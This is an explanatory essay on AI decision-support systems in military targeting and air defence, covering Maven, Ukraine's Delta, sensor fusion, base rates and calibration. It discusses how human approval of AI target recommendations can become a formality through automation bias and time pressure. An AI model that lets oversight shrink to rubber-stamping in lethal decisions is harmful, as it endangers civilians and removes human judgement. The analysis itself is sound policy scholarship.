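# AI decision support in defence and the human who shares the decision

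## What military decision aids do and where people decide

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help people decide what an object is, whether to attack it, which weapon to use and which plan to follow. They do this with AI decision-support systems, which turn data into assessments or recommendations for the person who decides. Much of this work is routine staff work, but some of it affects whether people live or die, and then it matters a good deal what the software contributes and what it leaves to the person.

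If a warship's radar detects an unidentified aircraft 40 nautical miles away, heading straight for the ship at 480 knots, the crew has five minutes before it is overhead. The ship's computers join successive radar returns into a track, a single moving symbol with a position, altitude, speed and heading. They can compare the track with civil air routes, register that the aircraft has not answered the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, calculate when it will be close enough to launch a missile, and move it to the top of a list of threats. The officer in charge has to decide whether it is an attacker or an airliner with a faulty transponder, whether there is time for another radio warning, and whether to fire if nobody answers.

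CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, a distinction that fits the ship well. The aircraft's speed and heading show where it will be in two minutes, but not what its pilot intends. Better software can reduce the uncertainty about intent but never remove it. Designers of naval decision aids have therefore studied crews as well as radar. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher used a series of studies of how US Navy crews judge air threats to build a model of that judgement, from which they derived guidelines for the display of an air defence decision aid.

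The software on the ship raises a false alarm if it flags the airliner as a threat, and makes a miss if it fails to flag a real attacker. Designers can change how much evidence the software needs before it flags a track, which usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The officer may then correct the software's error, repeat it, or add a new one by dismissing a true warning.

Firing on the aircraft is a critical call, meaning a decision that nobody can undo and that, if mistaken, could wrongly kill people, lose one's own forces or escalate a conflict. Holding fire is also a critical call, because the ship may not survive if the aircraft is attacking. The officer is a human co-decider if every critical action must wait for the officer's own judgement as well as the AI's recommendation. An officer who fires just because the symbol on the screen turned red has not exercised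 that judgement.

### The targeting cycle

The ship's crew responds to threats that come to it, but armed forces more often look for targets to attack. They organise this work as a targeting cycle, in which they find, identify, approve, strike and assess each target. AI now contributes to every step.

1. **Finding.** Analysts search video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages for anything of military interest. Image-recognition models can pick out vehicles and weapons, and language software can sift the intercepts, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop Saying "AI"*.
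2. **Identifying.** Somebody has to establish what the object is, whose it is and whether it is a lawful target. Software helps through sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, and by ranking the candidates. Target vetting, a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, has to happen before anyone approves a strike.
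3. **Approving.** A commander, often with a military lawyer at hand, weighs the military gain against the expected harm to civilians. Software can supply the strike options and an estimate of that harm.
4. **Striking.** Once a person approves, software can send the target data and the fire order to the unit that will shoot. The US military's main platform, the Maven Smart System built by Palantir, does this for Army artillery, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*.
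5. **Assessing.** Analysts work out what the strike did and whether the target needs another. Maven supports this step as well.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative case in which machine output and human choice alternate. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social-media posts from people living nearby. It produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The software pairs aircraft with munitions and offers several courses of action, which are proposed plans that assign forces, weapons, routes and times to a military task. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and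 the revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and the lawyer must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

People make real choices throughout that example, but only among the options on the screen. The software has already determined which sites to list, in what order, and which weapons to offer. At the approval step, a commander can reject a false alarm because it is displayed, but never sees what the software missed, including dangerous omissions such as a school left out of the estimate of civilian harm.

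### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person selected is only semi-autonomous. By the same test, a simple machine can be an autonomous weapon, and a very capable one is decision support if it only provides results for a commander to act on.

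The human roles are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If the person's role is to decide, the weapon does not fire without their order, which is usually called "human in the loop". If the person holds a veto, the attack goes ahead unless they stop it, which is called "human on the loop". The Pentagon calls weapons with such a veto "human-supervised", which is a little confusing because people often supervise weapons without having a veto. A supervisor may switch a system on, set the area and hours in which it can act, and watch how it performs over a day without seeing any single attack in time to stop it. On the ship, the officer who decides gives the order to fire and is the only one of the three who is a human co-decider. The officer with a veto watches a countdown, and the officer who only supervises put the system into automatic mode an hour ago.

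Formally, only human approval separates a targeting aid from an autonomous weapon. US commanders insist that humans will keep this role. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open their study with a statement that Admiral Brad Cooper posted in March 2026: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Critics mostly accept that a human approves, but ask how much judgment goes into the approval.

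*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on military autonomy, argues that short decision windows and automation bias turn nominal supervision into rubber-stamping. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different choice. The argument concerns people who hold a veto, but haste and deference can also make a required approval a formality. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the problem starts earlier. In their view, the software has structured the decision before the human gets involved, so even a careful reviewer starts from a frame that someone else's model built.

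Human review is a meaningful check only if the reviewer would stop a bad recommendation. That requires time, some evidence from outside the software, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, the system behaves like an autonomous weapon with a delay, however it is officially described. A hundred approvals in a row are weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since all hundred recommendations may have been correct.

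Some analysts would address this by widening the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that software which selects targets and directs munitions should itself count as one. This would cover a good deal of software, not only the drones and missiles people usually picture. But the proposed definition keeps the words "without further intervention by a human operator", so it still excludes a system that waits for approval, unless that approval is too cursory to count as intervention. The proposal therefore leaves the original question unresolved. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means.

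Wood and colleagues have good reason to keep the categories apart, because the problems differ. With weapons that have narrowly limited autonomy, the main concern is whether the machine is reliable and predictable. Software that recommends targets also raises the concern that people will hand over to it the moral and legal burden of deciding who might die. When human approval becomes a formality, both problems arise. The outcome then depends on how reliable the machine is, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing, does not cover decision support.

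### From decision trees to language models

Wood and colleagues note that decision-support systems date from the 1970s, well before modern AI. The early ones relied on decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question until the program reaches a recommendation. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot air defence missile and the Aegis naval combat system. Both incorporated expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Both could also engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically when operators switched on the relevant mode, so the same equipment could be a decision aid or an autonomous weapon depending on the mode. Crews using each system later shot down aircraft that were no threat.

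An early success among planning aids was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the US military introduced in 1991 to schedule the transport of people and supplies. Its developers built a prototype in eight weeks, in time to help move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. According to a widely repeated estimate, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI in the previous thirty years.

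The larger change came when developers stopped writing the rules by hand and began training models on data. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, aimed to use such models to recognise objects in drone video. By October 2022 the Pentagon was dividing the project up, and an official complained that Congress was holding up the move (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. Two years later, 20 people in the corps were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, but this comparison does not show how many of the targets were right.

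Since 2024 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have been added to these platforms. They draft reports, summarise intelligence and let officers ask questions in ordinary English. Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of Maven, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Language models bring a new kind of error because they can attach a fluent justification to a wrong answer, where an older aid might produce only a wrong score. CSET warns that such fabricated reasons can make users more willing to accept the answer.

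Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 operation against Iran. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many people worked in parallel, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, but it gives an idea of how many approvals were needed.

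### The main families of use

Air defence and targeting have the longest record and the most obvious critical decisions. They differ mainly in who sets the time limit. In air defence the attacker sets it, because an incoming missile leaves the defender only seconds or minutes to decide. A fixed target such as a bridge allows more time, so when a commander feels rushed to strike one, the pressure usually comes from his own side.

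Planning is slower and requires coordinating far more things. To schedule a day of air strikes, US planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers. The standard cycle takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that planners have recently done much of the target-list work in spreadsheets and slides that are notoriously hard to keep consistent. They think AI could shorten the cycle considerably, though the system they describe does not yet exist.

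Logistics follows from the other two, because guns that fire faster run out of ammunition sooner. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, although Stanley told Harper's conference audience that the Pentagon is still not good at connecting its supply chains. Most logistics recommendations are not critical calls, because someone can usually redirect a truck, but a few are, such as which unit gets the last shells.

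In medical triage, a medic has to rank the wounded when there are too few stretchers or evacuation seats. Software can estimate from vital signs who is getting worse. If it misses a patient who is getting worse, that person goes without urgent care, while a false alarm takes a seat from someone who needed it, so both errors harm the medic's own side.

Nuclear warning involves the fewest decisions and the highest stakes. Software can screen satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch, and the people who receive an alert may have only minutes to judge whether the attack is real. If the software misses a launch, the government could get no warning, and if leaders believe a false alarm, they could start a nuclear war by mistake.

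## From sensor data to a recommended target

All of these uses depend on software that turns measurements into a recommendation in steps. For example, a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood, and a computer-vision model marks the launcher. Other software follows it if it drives off and adds data from other sensors. Analysts compare the result with what they already know about the area, and eventually a commander sees the launcher on a list with a recommended weapon beside it. Each step relies mostly on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can reach the commander looking just like a correct entry.

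### Collection

In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources, and the number has since grown considerably, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The sources include drone video, satellite images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many use their own data formats, so software first has to convert everything to a common format with a place and time attached. Analysts used to do this by hand, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, estimated that 97 percent of the work went into assembling the data and 3 percent into analysing it.

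Sensors also collect far more material than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures.

If cloud covers the wood, or the satellite passes an hour before the launcher arrives, the later steps have no data on the launcher. An empty patch on the map can mean that nothing is there or that no sensor covered the area, and the difference matters to a unit about to drive through. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told The Wire China that on drone boats with a single camera, a splash of seawater on the lens can interrupt the tracking of a ship.

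### Detection

The picture of the wood goes into a computer-vision model. To train such a model, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and name what is in each box. A program adjusts the model until its boxes and names match theirs. Given a new picture, the model produces boxes, each with a class such as "launcher" and a score for how well the object fits that class. The analyst sees the boxes that score above a chosen level, which are yellow on a Maven screen.

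The model depends on good labels, and Project Maven had trouble getting them. It first relied on volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and they sometimes wrote expletives on the images when they got fed up. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's vision models, now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

Project Maven's first models, sent to Somalia in 2017 to search drone video, performed poorly. They examined each frame of video separately, so they might detect a truck in one frame, lose it in the next and detect it again in the third. The marks flickered on the screen and appeared on nearly everything. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software, Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. They returned to it after a Maven contractor joined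 them and helped tune it. During one live raid, a model then detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of the detections were still wrong, Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. A tool with that error rate can still be useful if someone has time to discard the false detections.

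Models also do badly on anything missing from their training images. Maven's models had trained largely on desert footage, and in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022 they failed on objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The team then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its vendors retrain the models, and the scores began to recover. That took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war. Computing power is another constraint. A senior Pentagon official told the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure computing is one of its biggest problems.

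Analysts are supposed to catch the errors made by BAS-T (Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting), the part of Maven that searches satellite images, hundreds of kilometres at a time, for launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. They accept or reject each detection, and developers use those verdicts to improve the next version, as Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, explains in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in about mid-2023. Soldiers also noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse, and sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy slipped, according to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*. That is a good sign, but it does little to catch targets the software misses. To find a launcher the software hasn't marked, an analyst has to search the image again, which the software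 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Public figures on accuracy conflict. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) records a claim by the NGA's director that its models match or exceed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. In one set of tests, however, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. Both could be true, since the models have changed and results vary so much with terrain. Manson found that the project long struggled to compare its models with people because it had no baseline for human performance. Its staff also argued that the comparison was unfair, because an algorithm can search areas that no team of people could cover and leave people to check what it finds. That is a reasonable argument for using the software to search, but doing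 so makes the human check more important.

### Radar images and sonar echoes

The corps runs the same search on radar pictures. Synthetic-aperture radar works at night and through cloud because it sends out its own radio pulses. It combines the echoes received along the satellite's path into an image of how strongly each spot reflects radar, which has little to do with how the spot looks to the eye. A launcher appears as a cluster of bright points that changes shape with the angle of the vehicle or the satellite, so a model needs labelled radar images of each vehicle from many sides. Farm machinery with many metal edges can produce a similar cluster.

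A small sonar experiment from 1988 gives an idea of how much the viewing angle matters. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski worked with 208 sonar echoes, some from a metal cylinder on the seabed and some from a rock of similar shape. They reduced each echo to 60 numbers, one for the energy in each frequency band, and trained a small neural network to tell the two objects apart. When they divided the echoes into training and test sets at random, their best network classified about 85 percent of the test echoes correctly. When they ensured that both sets covered all the angles, the figure rose to about 90 percent. Trained human listeners scored between 88 and 97 percent, though they heard the actual sounds and may have picked up cues missing from the 60 numbers.

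That network could classify an echo only as a cylinder or a rock, so it would have labelled a sunken engine block as one or the other. Any classifier without an "unknown" category has the same problem with objects that were not in its training set, and the sea contains many of them.

### Tracking and fusion

Suppose the launcher now drives off at 10 metres a second while a drone sends back a picture every 30 seconds. Tracking software uses the last known position and speed to predict that the launcher will be 300 metres further down the road in the next picture. If a new detection is close enough to that point, the software adds it to the track and corrects the estimated speed. If no detection matches for several pictures, it drops the track. Tracking is weakest when two vehicles are close together. If a lorry overtakes the launcher under some trees, both may come out near the predicted point,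 and the software can start following the lorry while still labelling it "launcher".

Sensor fusion then combines the drone's reports with those of other sensors. In the simplest case, the software averages them, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. Suppose a radar places a launcher 1,000 metres along the road and a drone places it at 1,060 metres, each with a typical error of 20 metres. The two reports are close enough to be of the same vehicle, so the software places it at 1,030 metres. Combining them reduces the typical error from 20 metres to about 14 (20 divided by the square root of two).

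Merging two reports into a single track works well if there is only one launcher. If there are two, parked 60 metres apart, the operator sees one symbol on an empty stretch of road, and the software reports that position with more precision than either of the correct reports had.

Fusion can also go wrong when the same sighting arrives twice, a risk that grows with the number of feeds. For example, the system may receive a drone video and then a written intelligence summary that mentions what the video showed. Unless the software tracks where each report came from, the second looks like independent confirmation of the first.

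Using different types of sensors helps against decoys. An inflatable launcher can fool a camera, but it has no warm engine and barely reflects radar. A better decoy contains a heater and metal reflectors, so all the sensors give the same wrong result.

Maven fuses some sensor data by computer and leaves the rest to the user. Chabrier-Montijo writes that the BAS-T algorithms combine data from several sensors into an assessment of the enemy equipment in an area. Much of what CSIS calls fusion only puts every source on one map, so that the user can switch between the radar picture and the video. This gives the user more work but keeps the original reports in view, so somebody can notice when there are two launchers rather than one.

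### Matching against stored intelligence

Before an object with a position and a label can become a target, somebody has to connect it to what the armed forces already know, such as which unit owns launchers of this type, whether this one was on the map yesterday and what the buildings next to it are for. In the 18th Airborne Corps, an algorithm processes the satellite image, and the detections then appear in Maven for the whole staff. An artillery intelligence officer and the image analysts vet them against three documents that the commander has approved in advance. The first lists the enemy equipment most worth destroying, the second specifies how recent and precise the information must be, and the third specifies when and how to attack each type of target.

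This step fails when the records are out of date. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency and the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), outdated maps also appear to have led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Better detection would not have prevented the Belgrade error, because the planners knew where the building was but were wrong about who was inside, which satellite pictures rarely show.

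### Ranking and choice of weapon

Nadibaidze and her co-authors divide decision aids into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive types. Up to this point, the software has been mostly descriptive. It becomes prescriptive when it ranks the targets and suggests how to strike them.

In the Iran war, commanders could have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Any such ranking contains a judgement about how much a radar station is worth compared with a missile battery, and the list does not show who made that judgement or when. The new list also depends on the damage reports. If a model fails to recognise that a tank without its turret has been destroyed, as happened in Ukraine, the wreck may go back on the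 list and somebody may risk an aircraft to hit it again.

Next the software pairs the target with a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, Maven shows the aircraft and other weapons nearby, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This part needs no machine learning. Older rule-based aids already did this kind of calculation, and they always give the same answer to the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its speed and fuel. The result still depends on the data. If the fuel figure is an hour old, the top-ranked aircraft may not be able to reach the target. A ranking based on time, distance and fuel alone can also put an aircraft first when its only bomb is far too large for a target beside a village.

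Once a person has chosen a target, the order has to reach the unit that will fire. In an exercise in January 2023, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to detect training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. The corps sent one target to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and passed another through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs in North Carolina. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says the whole process used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

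Copying by hand causes errors, so connecting the systems should make strikes safer in that respect. Manson describes a case in Afghanistan in 2001 when a targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position, and the strike hit the American team that had called it in. A linked system could reject a target that coincides with friendly troops. But it could also pass on a wrong coordinate in a second, without anyone retyping it who might notice that it looked odd.

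### What the operator sees

How the screen shows a detection can affect the decision. In Somalia, the Maven team had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a coloured blob. A blob is easy to see, but it can hide whether the person is carrying a weapon on their shoulder, which the operator needs to know. Neither shows why the model marked that person. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that an Army officer who described agreeing with detections in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept.") had little insight into why the machine had flagged them.

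Maven's builders counted six points in the process where a human used to be involved. In Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers had taken over at three of them, and the human had become a supervisor at a fourth. A person still made the final decision to strike, but now relied on several earlier judgements that no human had made individually.

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven's language model to the rest of the system, as well as tools for analysing uploaded documents and for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own data. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of features it was still planning, an analyst asks about the situation on the battlefield, receives information and proposed courses of action, and starts parts of the plan from the same window. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that language models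 can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

The language model comes last in the chain, so its input includes any earlier errors. If a vision model has labelled a timber lorry as a launcher and a busy analyst has clicked "accept", the language model may produce a convincing account of a missile unit moving into the wood, with the lorry as its main evidence. An analyst can check this by opening the original picture, but the more detections the account draws on, the less likely anyone is to open every picture.

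Language models have made the process faster. By Manson's account, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day without them and 5,000 with them. That is far above the daily rate of strikes in the Iran campaign, so processing capacity was probably no longer what limited the strikes. Commanders could choose to use some of the spare capacity to check targets more carefully.

### Growth, and the 20-person comparison

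Maven had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. The number has since doubled about every seven months, a little slower than the six months Palantir claims. NATO acquired its own version in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The department has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027.

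Probasco is the source of the comparison between the 18th Airborne Corps's 20 people and the 2,000 of 2003. The specific claim is that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The research team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The date of the result is uncertain, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022 and CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

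The comparison measures how many people were needed to reach a certain level of performance, and it includes no error rate. The corps achieved its result in exercises, with practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Satellites and networks also improved in the twenty years between the two, so some of the reduction in staff would have come without AI. The count of 20 covers the targeting cell, but at least 21 companies helped to build the system, and Palantir engineers worked alongside the soldiers in exercises.

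Even if the true ratio were ten to one, the saving would be real and every army would want it. An exercise is also a good place to measure accuracy, because the organisers know where they put the targets and can count what the cell missed. In June 2023 the corps trained for high volume in an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an Hour", which presented its analysts with thousands of detections. Its leaders hope to reach that rate in battle. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds to accept or dismiss a target, which is enough time to look at a picture but hardly enough to find out who has moved into a building.

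### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's armed forces use their own system, Delta, which shows friendly and enemy positions on a live map. Soldiers can open it on a phone, tablet or laptop, according to the government site Digital State. Like Maven, it draws on many kinds of data, and it exchanges information with Kropyva, a programme popular with artillery units, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services.) One module streams drone video to command centres. Another lets headquarters assign areas and flight paths to drone crews and coordinate them with air defence and electronic warfare units, Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) reports.

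Delta relies heavily on data that troops enter themselves. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that they add more than eight million objects to the map every month. The system also carries 75,000 video streams a day, and a built-in AI platform called Avengers searches video for enemy equipment. Ukraine's prime minister said, in remarks reported by UNITED24 Media, that Avengers detects 70 percent of this equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds. Night detection was still in development at the time. The 70 percent figure implies that Avengers misses three items in ten, but judging its accuracy also requires the number of false alarms, because a model that marked every vehicle on the road would miss very little while raising many false alarms.

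Delta's advantage may be its record of what happens after a strike. In June 2026 Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in the system, and over the past year it has collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements. With that many recorded outcomes, an army can find out how often the detections it acted on led to a real target, though it learns much less about the ones it ignored.

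### Warning aircrews

The same kind of processing can keep people away from a threat. On the first day of the Iran war, a small team in US Air Force Special Operations Command saw that Iranian defences were endangering its Reaper drones and other aircraft. The warnings were classified Top Secret, and it took people 20 to 30 minutes to get one to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. A drone flying at 200 knots covers more than 60 nautical miles in that time. The team used AI tools to convert the relevant intelligence to Secret level and send it to the crews in two to three seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, described this to a Senate committee in May 2026 (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

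Conley said the command has data indicating that the tool saved "a lot of aircraft", but gave no number. Avoided losses are hard to count because nobody knows which aircraft would otherwise have flown into range of a missile. The basic claim is still plausible, since a warning that arrives 20 minutes late is often useless.

Conley also said that the tool puts humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", so nobody approves each message before it goes out. That is easier to accept here than in targeting, because a false alarm makes a crew fly a detour and burn some fuel. A missed threat is more serious, especially once crews assume that a clear display means a safe route. The conversion also has to remove whatever would reveal the source of the intelligence, and this may include the detail that told the crew how much to rely on it.

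## How certain a recommendation is and when to act on it

When a vehicle appears on the target list as a launcher, the commander needs to know how likely that label is to be correct. The software puts a score beside the label, and the manufacturer can usually report how well the detector did in tests. Neither number is enough, because the likelihood also depends on what proportion of the vehicles the sensor looked at are launchers.

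### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector scans an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The base rate, meaning the share of observed objects that are targets, is 1 percent. The detector flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. That gives 95 correct flags and 198 false ones (2 percent of 9,900), so only 95 of the 293 flags, or 32 percent, are correct. An officer who knows that the detector finds 95 percent of launchers might easily assume that each flag is 95 percent likely to be correct.

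Bayes' rule, the general method for this calculation, is easiest to use with odds. Before the flag, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector flags 95 percent of launchers and 2 percent of other vehicles, so a flag multiplies the odds by 47.5 (95 divided by 2). The new odds are 47.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 32 percent.

The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

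| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | about 5% |

An army rarely knows the base rate, because the enemy hides its launchers, but the army can affect that rate by choosing where to search. A search around a known missile base might resemble the top row, and a search of the whole province the bottom row. If a commander widens the search, each flag becomes less reliable even though the software hasn't changed.

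If a second sensor with the same error rates examines the 293 flagged vehicles, it flags about 90 of the 95 launchers but only about 4 of the 198 others. A vehicle that both sensors flag therefore has a probability of about 96 percent of being a launcher. This figure holds only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. A written report that repeats the first sensor's findings would agree with all 293 flags, so the probability would stay at 32 percent.

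Real sensors usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the 198 false flags are decoys good enough to fool both sensors. Then the second sensor confirms about 101 false flags along with the 90 launchers, and the probability that a vehicle flagged by both is a launcher is only 47 percent. An army that strikes only when both sensors flag a vehicle also misses about 10 of the 100 launchers, instead of the 5 it would miss with one sensor.

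### The threshold for acting

Whether 96 percent is enough depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the object is a real target, B the benefit of a correct strike and C the cost of a wrong one. A strike gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. If holding fire counts as zero, the strike is worth more than holding fire when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

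If a wrong strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold for acting is a 50 percent chance that the strike is correct. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. Striking a launcher in an empty field therefore requires less certainty than striking an identical one beside a clinic, and a single threshold for a whole campaign will be wrong for one of them.

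B includes the losses that a strike prevents, which is why air defence crews face such low thresholds. Suppose firing at an attacker would save 300 sailors, and firing at an airliner would kill 290 passengers. If every life counts equally, the threshold is 49 percent, so the ship may fire at an aircraft that is as likely as not to be an airliner. Many people would reject that result, and they could argue that C should be larger because sailors have accepted a risk that passengers have not. The law can also forbid a strike even when the probability is above the threshold.

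Nobody can measure B and C precisely, so the formula can make a guess look like a calculation. It may be more useful for working out what a decision to strike assumes. A commander who strikes at 96 percent accepts that a wrong strike is at most about 23 times as bad as a correct one is good, and a lawyer can ask whether the commander believes that. The formula also leaves out the total number of errors. If each strike had a 96 percent chance of being correct, a campaign of 13,000 strikes, the number the Pentagon gave for Iran, would hit about 520 wrong targets.

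### Waiting for more information

A commander can often look again before choosing between striking and holding fire. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the 32 percent certainty from a single flag is too low to justify striking. But if the commander waits for the second sensor and strikes only the vehicles it confirms, the 293 flags lead to about 90 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones. The net gain is 90B − 36B = 54B, compared with zero for never striking.

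Delay reduces that gain because some launchers drive off. Waiting for the second sensor is still better than giving up unless more than 60 percent of the launchers escape. Once two sensors agree, the commander could already strike, so waiting for a third look is harder to justify. With the same error rates, it is worthwhile only if no more than about 35 percent of the launchers would escape in the meantime.

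New information is also useless if it cannot change the decision. After two sensors flag a target, a third that disagrees lowers the probability from 96 to 54 percent. If the threshold for striking is 90 percent, the commander would then cancel the strike. If it is 50 percent, the commander would strike whatever the third sensor reported, so consulting it would only take time.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, prove a related result for AI agents that can ask a person or a tool for help. They look for the policy that asks least often while limiting how often the agent fails to ask when help would have improved its answer. The best policy is to ask whenever the probability of an improvement exceeds a fixed threshold, which is different from asking whenever the agent is unsure. If an analyst has only the same blurred picture as the software,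 sending the case to the analyst takes time and gains little. The same reasoning applies to deferral rules, under which the machine hands a case to a person.

The algorithm developed by Kiyani and colleagues also requests help in a few randomly chosen cases where it predicts no benefit, because otherwise nobody would find out when that prediction was wrong. An army could do the same by checking a random sample of its AI system's most confident recommendations. Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as medical diagnosis and mathematics, where help arrives and the correct answer is known, but neither is guaranteed in a war.

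### Calibration

These calculations are only as good as the probabilities that go into them. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the calls it makes at 80 percent confidence are correct. Testers measure calibration by grouping many calls by stated confidence and working out the share of each group that was correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against stated confidence, and a perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal.

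The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups calls by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of calls in each group. Suppose a system makes 600 calls at 95 percent confidence, of which 90 percent are right, and 400 calls at 70 percent, of which 70 percent are right. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0, or 3 percentage points. This small average comes entirely from the most confident calls, which are the ones people act on. Those calls are wrong 10 percent of the time, twice the rate that 95 percent confidence implies.

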